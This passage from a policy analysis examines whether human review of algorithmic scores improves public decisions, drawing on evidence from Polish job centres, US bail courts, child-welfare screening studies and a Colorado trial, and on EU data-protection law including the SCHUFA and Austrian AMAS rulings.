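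The interviews show the variety of responses better than they show how common each one is. Two of the four sites had not yet put their tool into everyday use, so practitioners there described what they expected to do. People also misjudge how they would decide. The one practitioner who deferred to the tool had said earlier in her interview that the number of warning flags would not guide her decision. But when asked to imagine a child with five flags whom she had met and had no worries about, she said she would investigate at once.

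### When disagreeing is costly

Poland introduced a profiling system for unemployed people in 2014. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, reports in *Poland* that the software used 24 pieces of information to place each person in one of three categories, which determined the help they could apply for. People in the third category, about 30 percent of the total, were in practice offered little. The government meant the system to be advisory and clerks could refuse its results, but according to early statistics they refused just under one in a hundred.

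The clerks' opinion of the system cannot explain such a low figure. In the government's own evaluation, 44 percent of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted the system changed. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked time to consider the results in detail and also feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Effort and blame are both factors in the previous section's model, and they can produce deference without automation bias.

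The override rate may also exaggerate the computer's control. Much of the information came from an interview in which the clerk converted spoken answers into fixed options. For instance, the clerk had to choose the main obstacle to finding work from a list of 22. A clerk who wanted a different category could choose an option that favoured it, and this would not be recorded as an override. AlgorithmWatch describes large differences between offices. In many, the computer effectively decided, while in others its result was one part of a wider assessment. It also reports that staff sometimes adjusted decisions to suit what the unemployed person expected.

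In *How Context Matters*, a later mixed-methods study of the same algorithm, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that earlier work focused too much on the mental limits of individual staff. The study identifies four kinds of influence on how caseworkers supervised the system: policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology itself. On that view, two equally careful clerks could have very different override rates because they worked in different offices. The government abandoned profiling in 2019, after Poland's constitutional court ruled that parliament should have specified the data the system used.

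Officials sometimes depart from automated advice even when doing so is burdensome. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool scores reports of possible child abuse or neglect and requires staff to refer some of them for further assessment. Snow cites a Stanford evaluation in which 39 percent of practitioners did not make referrals the tool had required. This is a share of practitioners, so it cannot be compared directly with the Polish figure, which is a share of results. Lee and colleagues cite another study of child welfare hotline staff, who overrode mistaken scores even though each override needed a supervisor's approval.

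Part of the explanation may be that the staff had different information. A hotline worker has heard the caller describe the child, so she may know things that the score misses. The Polish clerk's interview consisted largely of the questions that the computer used, so unless he asked about something else, he had little independent reason to disagree. Professional standing could matter too, since social workers expect to answer for their own judgement and their managers expect it of them.

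### Which way the advice points

In 2011 Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory before trial and introduced a default that favoured leniency. The law set a presumptive outcome based on the defendant's score, and judges had to explain any departure from it. Judges are more independent than most administrators, and the default came from a statute rather than the design of a software interface. The case therefore shows how a legal default works, and only indirectly how officials treat software.

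In a 2018 study, Megan Stevenson compared Kentucky's detention rates before and after the reform. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's summary, more defendants were released before trial immediately after the change, but the increase almost disappeared within a few years. Because the study compares two periods, other changes in the state's courts may have contributed to these shifts. Still, a presumption backed by a duty to give reasons evidently did not keep judges' decisions lenient for long.

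American immigration officers showed the same tendency before 2017, overriding recommendations to release far more often than recommendations to detain. Snow found a milder form of it in her interviews. She described a boy whom the tool rated as low risk apart from poor school attendance. She then said that staff had closed a nearly identical case the week before, and that the child had turned out to be suffering abuse. Several practitioners said they would treat the boy with more caution than the tool advised. The only practitioner who deferred to the tool was following a warning, and Snow suspects the reason was aversion to risk rather than faith in the software. She found nobody who would go against their own judgement and decide not to intervene because a child's score was low.

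In all three settings, people followed advice more readily when it favoured the cautious course, which fits the unequal blame described in the previous section. A single override rate can therefore be misleading. An office that rejects 10 percent of recommendations might reject favourable and unfavourable ones equally often, or it might reject nearly every recommendation in the claimant's favour and almost none against her. For the cleaner, the relevant figure is how often officers reject a recommendation to suspend.

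### Stereotypes

Officials may also follow advice about some people but not others, a pattern called selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for this in their second experiment by varying the surname of the teacher with the lowest score. Some versions used a typical Dutch surname and others a common Moroccan one, El Amrani. Among 792 citizens of Dutch descent, 8.6 percent followed the score against the Dutch teacher and 12.3 percent against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher.

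This is weaker evidence than many summaries imply. The result is statistically significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in one direction (p = 0.042, against 0.083 in a two-sided test). That choice of test is defensible because the researchers had chosen the direction in advance. But the result was no longer significant when they excluded participants who had not read the task properly.

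Most of the gap also came from participants who believed consultants had produced the score. In that group, the share following the score rose from 6.2 percent for the Dutch teacher to 12.9 percent for the Moroccan-Dutch teacher. Among those who believed an algorithm had produced it, the share rose only from 10.6 to 11.6 percent. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, so it does not show that algorithms protect minorities from prejudice. But there is little direct evidence in this experiment that people follow algorithms selectively.

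Civil servants showed the reverse pattern, following the score against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher in 5.0 percent of cases and against the Dutch teacher in 8.3 percent. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the benefits scandal had made them alert to discrimination, but acknowledge that civil servants answering a panel linked to the government may have wanted to appear fair. The scandal is also a reason not to take survey answers as a guide to conduct. Tax officials had checked the flagged claims by hand, and the Dutch data protection authority found discrimination in their individual investigations as well as in the automated selection.

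Two studies of Kentucky's courts examined decisions with real consequences. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report that Stevenson found judges more likely to accept low scores for white defendants and to override similar scores for Black defendants. According to Lee and colleagues, Alex Albright's 2019 study of the Kentucky reform found that judges were more likely to override the recommended default in favour of harsher bond conditions for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Judges' freedom to override the default thus widened racial disparities in detention.

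Statewide differences like these could arise even if no judge treated two similar people differently. If judges in mostly white counties followed the default more often than judges elsewhere, white defendants would benefit more overall. Still, the Kentucky findings are a stronger reason to take selective adherence seriously than the Dutch experiment, because they concern people's liberty and because a judge deciding a real case has less reason than a survey participant to try to look fair.

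### Does deference grow with use?

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that officials could defer more often as they gain experience with tools that perform well. They point to aviation and healthcare, where people have long worked with reliable automation and researchers have repeatedly found automation bias. Participants in a single survey have no such experience with the tool. If an algorithm has been right the last two hundred times, an officer may reasonably stop checking it and will then miss its next mistake.

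In the American courts, by contrast, automated advice lost influence over time. Kentucky's increase in releases faded, and judges in Virginia gradually made less use of a risk score for sentencing, according to research that Lee and colleagues cite. Higher scores in Virginia did lead to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. Unlike a pilot, who sees at once that the autopilot is holding its course, a judge rarely learns that a prediction was correct, particularly when she has detained the person it concerned. In many administrative decisions, officials are closer to the judge's position than the pilot's, so long use of a system need not give them a pilot's confidence in it. Workload could still lead them to follow its advice, as it seems to have done in Poland.

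All of these studies concern scores, categories or simple recommendations, and their findings may not carry over to text written by language models. Researchers can count how often officials accept or reject a score. The Home Office's asylum summaries propose no outcome, so a caseworker can rely entirely on one without leaving any record that she followed it. Researchers could adapt the method of the admissions experiment by having two equally good models summarise the same interview and giving each caseworker one of the summaries at random. If grants of asylum depended on which summary the caseworkers had read, the software would be influencing decisions that they believed were entirely their own.

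## Does the official's final word improve decisions?

An official's final word improves decisions only if the official's overrides correct more errors than they create, and the override rate does not show whether they do. Suppose a benefits office runs its tool on 1,000 yes-or-no cases. The tool is wrong in 100 cases, and officers override it in 50 of the 1,000, a rate of 5 percent. If 40 of the overrides correct errors and the other 10 turn right answers into wrong ones, 70 errors remain. If the officers override the same number of cases at random, about 5 overrides will correct an error and 45 will create one, leaving about 140 errors.

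If a tool makes E errors and officers override it n times, h of those overrides correct an error and the other n − h introduce one. The number of errors left is E − h + (n − h), or E + n − 2h, so overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them are right.

| Overrides that correct an error, out of 50 | Errors left in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| 5 | 140 |
| 25 | 100 |
| 40 | 70 |
| 50 | 50 |

Getting more than half of the overrides right is hard when the tool is rarely wrong. If the tool is wrong 10 percent of the time, an officer who overrides at random will be right once in ten, so he has to be right five times as often as chance to break even. If the agency improves the tool until it is wrong only 2 percent of the time, he has to be right 25 times as often as chance.

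This arithmetic counts all errors as equally bad, but they rarely are. If wrongly stopping the cleaner's payment does three times as much harm as wrongly continuing it, overriding a suspension is worthwhile whenever the suspension has more than a 25 percent chance of being wrong. Overrides could then increase an office's total errors while reducing the harm they do.

Override rates also change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) studied homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers place households in emergency shelter or in scarcer transitional housing. They inferred a standard assignment rule from past records and counted departures from it as overrides. Caseworkers shifted their overrides towards a type of housing when people had recently moved out and freed places. Overrides also peaked on Mondays and early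 in the fiscal year, though staffing and intake schedules may explain these peaks.

Pokharel and colleagues also model an official who can override the system only a limited number of times. With two cases left and one override, she should use it on the first case only if it would do more good there than she expects it to do in the second. If every override became ten times as valuable, waiting would too, and she would override exactly as often as before. In this model, we therefore cannot infer the size of the benefit from how often an official overrides.

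### Judges who overrule a risk score

A better test compares what happened after officials' decisions with what would have happened if they had followed the tool. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) makes this comparison for 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic American city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges saw risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain, or 18 percent overall.

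A judge may override the algorithm because she is more lenient than its designers, or because she thinks it has misjudged the defendant. To separate the two, the researchers compared judges with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 83 percent of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed a court date or been arrested again if the algorithm had released the 83 percent with the lowest scores. If the judge predicts such misconduct better than the algorithm, it should be less common among the people she releases than among those the algorithm would have released.

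Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, so Angelova and colleagues used the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less by chance. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and the later conduct of those defendants gives a good idea of how all defendants below that score would have behaved. The researchers used the pattern across judges to estimate what would have happened if all of them had been released, and repeated this for a range of scores.

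Angelova and colleagues found that judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent, compared with letting the algorithm choose whom to release. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of judges made overrides that were no better than random. The version later published in the *Review of Economic Studies* reports the same 90/10 split.

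The better judges had similar demographics, politics and experience to the rest, though fewer had worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar-looking defendants, which supports the warning about override rates. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. Weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, for example. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. In a survey, they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and money.

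Limiting discretion to the best judges would be difficult because the estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise, even with thousands of cases, to identify the best reliably. A benefits office with a dozen officers would have even less chance of identifying its best decision-makers.

The judges also had little opportunity to learn information the algorithm lacked. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. An officer who rings the cleaner's employer gathers new information in a way that these judges did not. Even so, the result is strong evidence against assuming that a professional with the power to override an algorithm will use it well.

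Public pressure does not seem to improve decisions much. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges went back to their usual practice soon after the vote.

### Child-welfare staff and wrong scores

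The best-known evidence in favour of human review comes from Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline, where a screening tool gives each report a score from 1 to 20. Some time after the tool launched in August 2016, the county discovered that some of its input data was wrong because database queries were returning zeros where they should have found records. As a result, staff had seen wrong scores for some families.

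In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. Staff chose to investigate almost 60 percent of the families whose score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, and only around 30 percent of the other families in that range. The social workers who later visited offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others, which suggests that the hotline staff had picked up real signs of need.

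Staff were worse at noticing scores that were too high. Outside the highest band, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with correct ones. In the highest band, the tool labelled families for mandatory investigation unless a supervisor agreed otherwise. Staff investigated 66 percent of all families with this label and 57 percent of those who had it only because of the fault, so they only partly discounted the false labels.

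It probably helped that hotline staff could look up the correct records themselves, since the fault affected only the data that reached the tool, and that they had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether later recruits, who will not have had that practice, would do as well. Access to the records would not help much if the model gave the wrong weight to correct data. The study also measures wrong scores against the score the tool should have produced, which is itself only a prediction.

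In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) asked whether the same staff made the tool's decisions fairer. They compared the staff's decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every family that scored 15 or more. They first reported that staff cut the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates from 20 percentage points to 9. After the county supplied better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) revised the results in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

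| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The 17.9-point gap is hypothetical, because the county never let the tool decide. The hypothetical rule would also have investigated 58 percent of all children, far more than staff did, so part of the difference may come from its low threshold rather than from better human judgement. The bail study avoided this problem by comparing judges and the algorithm at the same release rate.

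Staff narrowed the gap at least partly by looking at the whole situation. In its account of the study, the research lab GroupLens (2022) describes a worker who checked a parent's criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. The tool used criminal history as an input, but the worker said that someone's time in prison ten years earlier "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

The new data reversed the findings on accuracy. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0 percent of children and staff for 46.5 percent. In the second, the tool was right for 48.4 percent and staff for 50.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the study can show which is more accurate. They add that staff were not trying to predict the outcomes the researchers scored them on, such as whether a court would later place the child in foster care.

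Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, use records from 2010 to 2020 to compare staff decisions before and after they had the tool. They find that the tool reduced the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 percentage points, from about 11, and nearly halved the gap in removals from home. The effects were concentrated among high-scoring families, for whom investigation was the default. Two of the three researchers helped to develop the tool, so some caution is warranted. If the findings are right, staff decided better with the tool than without it, but that doesn't rule out that staff also improved on what the tool would have done alone.

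### A trial with real children

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that people can make good decisions with the help of a tool. The randomised trial covered 4,681 children in a large Colorado county over 17 months from November 2020. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, they could also see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home. The score was advisory and did not take the new allegation into account.

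Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of harm, combining six kinds of hospital visit, was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children (p = 0.046). That result is barely significant at the usual 5 percent level, but the researchers had chosen the six measures in advance and took them from hospital records, which the social workers did not control.

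The teams got better at choosing among families with similar scores. They did not investigate more families or favour those with high scores. Their notes referred more often to siblings, custody and recent changes, so Grimon and Mills suggest that with the score, teams did not have to piece together a family's history and could give more attention to the current allegation. Almost all of the benefit came in complicated cases. The researchers cannot rule out that the score worked partly as a reminder to think about family history, whatever number it showed.

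The law did not allow a group in which the tool decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how children would have fared in one. They assumed that the tool would have investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. They also assumed, in the tool's favor, that no child would have suffered if it had skipped an investigation that the social workers carried out. Children still did slightly better when social workers used the tool, though the difference could be due to chance. The trial is therefore better evidence for giving social workers a score than for the claim that they make better decisions with the tool than it would make alone.

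It is not clear why these teams did so much better than the bail judges. The teams had the allegation, new information that they knew the tool lacked, and they discussed each report until they all agreed. A judge reading a form alone had neither advantage. But the studies also measured different outcomes in different ways, so showing which of these conditions matters would take a trial that varied them.

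### Ben Green's argument against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee such systems. He argues that these policies can make matters worse. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments allow algorithms in high-stakes decisions on the condition that a person oversees them.
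2. This protects the public only if overseers can tell good advice from bad and act on the difference.
3. People cannot do this reliably.
4. The policies therefore offer little protection, while making flawed tools look safe enough to adopt.
5. When a tool causes harm, the blame falls on the front-line official instead of on the agency that chose it or the company that built it.

Green and Yiling Chen had already tested the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms reliably. In experiments published in 2019, members of the public predicted the risk that criminal defendants posed. Participants who saw an algorithm's predictions still did worse than the algorithm alone, and they were poor judges of both its accuracy and their own.

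Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova later reached a similar result in *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), an online experiment with 292 people. Some participants could adjust the recommendations they received. Lee and colleagues note in their review of this research that these participants were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate. This is worse than rarely intervening, because the corrections go to the wrong cases.

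Participants in both sets of experiments were laypeople with no knowledge of their own about the people concerned, so the results may not apply to experienced social workers. The bail study, which examined professionals and real cases, supports Green, but De-Arteaga and colleagues' study and the Colorado trial are evidence against him. "People cannot do this reliably" is therefore too strong as a general statement. Green's argument depends only on the weaker claim that an agency cannot assume its officials will do it, and the evidence since 2022 supports that claim.

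Some evidence also supports his view that oversight makes people more comfortable with flawed tools. Sele and Chugunova's participants chose the algorithm over an equally accurate person 66 percent of the time. Being able to adjust the algorithm's recommendations raised this preference by 7 percentage points, but it also made the final decisions less accurate. Legislators and procurement officers may not respond in the same way.

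The claim about blame needs a qualification, because a recommendation may also protect the official who follows it. Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a mistake has milder consequences for a judge who followed a recommendation, which fits the unequal blame described earlier. This protection does not help a front-line worker whose agency tells the public after a scandal that a human made every decision. But officials who welcome the tool as protection have less reason to look for its errors.

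### Making the agency prove its case

Green proposes to replace reliance on individual overseers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all. If its plan depends on human oversight, it would also have to produce evidence that people can carry out the planned oversight. The public and its representatives would then have to review and approve this justification before the agency could go ahead.

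This makes the people who can still change the design responsible for finding its faults. A Michigan fraud investigator who saw one claimant at a time would have had difficulty noticing the fault in the agency's wage averaging, but a reviewer could have found it before it affected anyone.

Prior approval also has weaknesses. Four years after introducing their detention tool, American immigration authorities removed "release" from its options, so a review only at the start would have missed the change. The evidence is also hard to produce. Grimon and Mills needed 17 months, thousands of families and access to a whole state's hospital records. Many agencies could manage only a pilot, which may be too small to distinguish good oversight from bad. A reviewing body would then have to decide whether to approve a tool on weak evidence, and if it always refused, it would also block tools like the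 one in Colorado.

Someone still needs to look at the cleaner's file after the tool has institutional approval, because even a tool that deserves approval will be wrong about some claimants. Green's proposal is best understood as a condition for relying on officials, since the agency would have to show that they can do what the plan requires of them.

### What officials know, and what accuracy leaves out

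One reply to Green is that officials often have information that the tool lacks. The Colorado social workers had heard the allegation, and the hotline staff in Allegheny County could see records that the tool had processed incorrectly. In the benefits office, the program has the cleaner's quarterly wages but no record that her employer paid her in one month for work she did in another. In the bail study, however, judges also had extra information, and most of them used it badly. Extra information improves a decision only if it is relevant and the official gives it the right weight.

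Another argument for giving an officer the final word holds even if it does not make decisions more accurate. An officer can respond to what the cleaner said, give her reasons he can be held accountable for, and show mercy. Suppose the label is right and she did fail to declare a week's wages, but suspending her payments would leave her unable to pay her rent. If the law gives the officer discretion, he may lawfully continue the payments while she repays the money. A study that measured only whether he correctly identified undeclared earnings would miss this benefit, or might count his decision as a mistake.

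The bail study is less open to this objection than it may seem, because the law there required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of discretion is harder to measure where decision-makers may pursue several aims, as in sentencing. Many welfare and immigration decisions are more like sentencing in this respect.

But the tool may affect the values that officials bring to a decision. In a 2021 experiment by Green and Chen with 2,140 laypeople, some participants saw an algorithm's risk predictions before deciding on pretrial detention or government loans. The predictions changed how much weight they gave to risk. In the loan decisions, people became more cautious, and this shift alone reduced the aid they awarded by 8.3 percent. In the bail decisions, the equivalent shift increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 percent.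 A risk score can thus make people better informed about risk but also less willing to tolerate it, which would weaken the mercy that the human decision-maker was supposed to provide.

Mercy can also be unequal, as the overrides in Kentucky's courts suggest. Reasons, mercy and accountability all require an official who has considered the case. Carl confirms his files without opening them, so he offers the claimant none of these. The argument from human values is a reason for agencies to want real judgement, but it doesn't justify having an official sign decisions without that judgement.

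### When officials turn the code red

People may intervene in an automated process for reasons other than protecting someone from the machine, as events in the Chinese province of Henan show. Most of this debate assumes that protection is the aim. During the Covid-19 pandemic, China's health-code apps gave each user a green, yellow or red code based on their supposed risk of infection. A red code could keep people off trains and out of public buildings, or send them into quarantine.

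In June 2022, people who had lost access to their savings at several rural banks in Henan planned to protest in the provincial capital, Zhengzhou. Many found that their health codes had turned red although they had no known exposure to Covid-19. Later that month, the city's disciplinary authorities punished five officials and reported that officials had ordered red codes for 1,317 depositors, many of whom were not in Zhengzhou. The codes were wrong because officials had replaced the software's output with one that suited them, not because the software had misjudged the risk of infection.

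In these interventions, officials deliberately changed correct answers to wrong ones, so neither better training nor a clearer explanation of the algorithm would have prevented this. A rule that simply let officials change any output would have authorised these changes.

Someone with access to the underlying record and the authority to restore a green code could have helped the depositors, so the case does not count against every kind of human review. The station staff who turned depositors away were also human but, much like the benefits officer with his red label, they saw a colour and could not tell where it had come from. The depositors instead got their remedy after they publicised the red codes online and the story spread across the country.

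## When does data protection law count a decision as human?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". The claimants can rely on it only if the forty suspensions that Carl confirmed without opening a file count as solely automated. In that case, the benefits office needs a law that allows it to automate them, and the claimants gain rights to an explanation and to human review.

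Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the rule in Article 22 of the GDPR to a French statute of 1978, which barred courts from basing a decision that assessed someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. A 1995 EU directive extended the idea beyond courts, and Article 22 has applied since May 2018.

### The elements of Article 22

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, so the cleaner's suspension easily meets the third condition. The GDPR's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention as examples of decisions with similarly significant effects.

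Automated processing includes profiling, the use of software to evaluate someone's work, finances, health, behaviour or similar traits from personal data. The program that produced the red label profiles the cleaner because it uses her wage records to estimate whether she is likely to have hidden earnings. Profiling that merely informs an official is not a solely automated decision.

A solely automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Public bodies mostly have to rely on authorisation by law. A benefit claimant has no contract with the benefits office, and her consent is hardly free if refusing could leave her unable to pay the rent. Stricter conditions apply when the decision uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

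Zußner (2026), in *Austria*, gives examples of laws that authorise automated decisions. Austria's tax code treats an automated decision as approved by the competent authority, so no official has to sign it. Other statutes permit automated decisions on student grants and farm subsidies. Zußner finds that Austria has so far automated decisions only under bound powers, where specific facts, such as the birth of a child or a certain income, lead to an unambiguous legal result.

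Lawyers used to disagree about whether Article 22 bans the solely automated decisions it covers or only lets people object to them. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) considers the debate settled in favour of a ban with exceptions. The difference matters because people who do not know that software was involved would not know to object.

### The SCHUFA judgment

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, settled the debate in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When OQ asked how it had calculated the score, the agency explained the method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

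The Court took the elements of Article 22 in turn:

1. "Decision" has a broad meaning, because the GDPR's preamble includes measures that affect a person in many ways. It can cover the result of calculating how likely someone is to repay a debt.
2. SCHUFA produced the score by profiling, so the score rested solely on automated processing.
3. The score affected OQ significantly, because the bank drew strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

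The score was therefore an automated decision, even though the bank had the final say on the loan. The Court applied the word "solely" to how SCHUFA produced the score, which does not change when a bank employee reads the score and signs the refusal. The Court considered the bank's conduct only when assessing the score's effect.

The Court was also worried about a gap in protection, because people could lose their rights when two companies divided the work. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring under the rules on automated decisions. The bank might have to explain it but would generally lack the information.

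Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, noted that the outcome depended on a factual finding about how banks used the score. The same score could be an automated decision at a bank that nearly always follows it and mere information at one that gives it little weight. The finding also concerned only poor scores, so nobody had to show that good scores almost always led to loans. In the benefits office, the comparable fact would be how often a red label ends in suspension, regardless of how much attention officers pay to green ones.

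A public authority often both produces the score and acts on it. The gap in legal protection that worried the Court is then smaller, because the authority has both the program and the file and could explain them. But the Court's concern about evasion applies equally, because an authority could still avoid Article 22 by having an official sign whatever the program recommended.

A score that counts as a decision is forbidden unless an exception applies. The Court said that a law authorising such decisions must require sound statistical methods, measures to correct errors, data security and protection against discrimination. The law must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 expressly grants these last three rights only for decisions based on contract or consent, so the Court's reading matters for public bodies, which rarely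 rely on either.

### The Austrian job-seeker algorithm

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing a program called AMAS in 2016 to estimate job seekers' chances of finding work. The program used data such as age, gender, education, health, caring responsibilities and career history to sort them into groups with high, medium or low chances. The AMS meant to concentrate its help on the middle group. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people in the low group could still get 90 to 95 percent of the support on offer, but not the expensive specialised training.

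Advisers were to discuss the result with the job seeker and then choose the group themselves. The AMS planned to make the program compulsory for advisers from January 2021, but Austria's data protection authority banned it in August 2020. The authority found no adequate legal basis for the profiling and considered the result an automated decision. It accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but argued that advisers might adopt the result routinely because consultations had become shorter.

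The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020. It held that Article 22 covered only decisions made without any human intervention, and that the guidelines clearly left the decision to advisers. The court thought that if advisers copied the results anyway, this would affect whether the AMS was enforcing its rules, not whether the system was lawful. This distinction is hard to defend if the design encourages copying. Short appointments are part of the system, and copying a result under that time pressure is not an unusual misuse of it.

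Two weeks after SCHUFA, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, overturned that ruling in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023). The advisers' final say did not settle the matter, because the banks in SCHUFA also had the final say. The judges accepted that training and guidelines might show that advisers did not rely exclusively on AMAS. But the AMAS result could still be decisive in their choice of group, and the lower court had not established which other factors affected that choice or how much.

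In this judgment, the court said that AMAS would be an automated decision if its result decisively determined the group, and it sent the case back because the necessary facts were missing. *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes* (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025) describes the judgment as classifying AMAS as an automated decision, which goes further than the court did.

The judges also distinguished permission to process data from permission to automate a decision. The statute governing the AMS described the service's tasks clearly enough to justify using job seekers' data, including some health data, to assess their prospects, but it did not authorise automated decisions under Article 22. If the lower court found that AMAS was decisive, the AMS would need a sufficiently clear legal basis other than its general power to carry out its tasks.

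On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS, this time finding that the advisers' involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature". According to PPC Land, the court found that advisers had to interview each job seeker before assessing them and had training in factors the program ignored, such as motivation, debt and housing. They could see an explanation of the classification and ask a colleague to check a doubtful result. They could correct the result, and in some cases had to, and the software could not overwrite a correction. Managers could monitor how often advisers made changes and intervene if someone accepted every result.

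These are better safeguards than a bare right to disagree. But the AMS never made the program compulsory, so the court had only a pilot from which to judge the planned nationwide use. It rejected expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations, because it saw no sign that advisers would do so despite their instructions. Clerks in Polish job centres rarely used their power to refuse the computer's result, which is a reason to doubt the court's view.

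| | Austrian advisers, as the court found | Polish clerks, in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Could correct the result, and sometimes had to | Could refuse the result |
| Information | A personal interview and an explanation of the result | An interview consisting largely of the computer's questions |
| Time | An interview before every assessment, though the privacy authority said consultations had become shorter | Mostly too little to consider results in detail |
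| Changes of outcome | Managers could monitor them | Fewer than one in a hundred |

The comparison does not prove that Austrian advisers would have behaved like the Polish clerks, since the advisers would probably have had more information and more support for disagreeing. But a court reading only the Polish rules would have found that the clerks also had formal authority. Once a system is in use, figures on what officials actually change are much better evidence than instructions.

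The September 2025 ruling is the latest known outcome. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), an entry in the EU agency's database, records that the data protection authority could bring only an extraordinary appeal. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020, losing work worth about €2.5 million. The program therefore no longer exists, although the Eurofound entry says the ruling supports its continued use. The head of the service, Johannes Kopf, said it would not revive the project.

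### Finding out about a score

A job seeker or benefit claimant can hardly contest a score she doesn't know about. The GDPR gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to Rijo, the EU's highest court held in February 2025 that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. An organisation that wants to protect a trade secret cannot refuse to answer, but must put its claim to the competent authority or court.

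This right has the same threshold as Article 22. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) confirmed this in June, in a case about a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. Austria's data protection authority had ordered the credit agency to explain the score, and the Federal Administrative Court had dismissed the agency's challenge because such scores were generally decisive for how its customers dealt with people. The higher court annulled that judgment because the lower court had not established that a specific decision about this man relied decisively on the score and significantly affected him.

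That requirement is difficult for people affected by non-exclusive decisions. The cleaner can point to a specific decision, because she has the letter suspending her payment. But she has a right to information about the program only if the label was decisive, and she needs that information to show that it was. She can still request her personal data under the general right of access, and a regulator or court can question the office. Someone whose file stayed at the bottom of a queue is worse off, because she may have no decision to point to.

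### The British rules since February 2026

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

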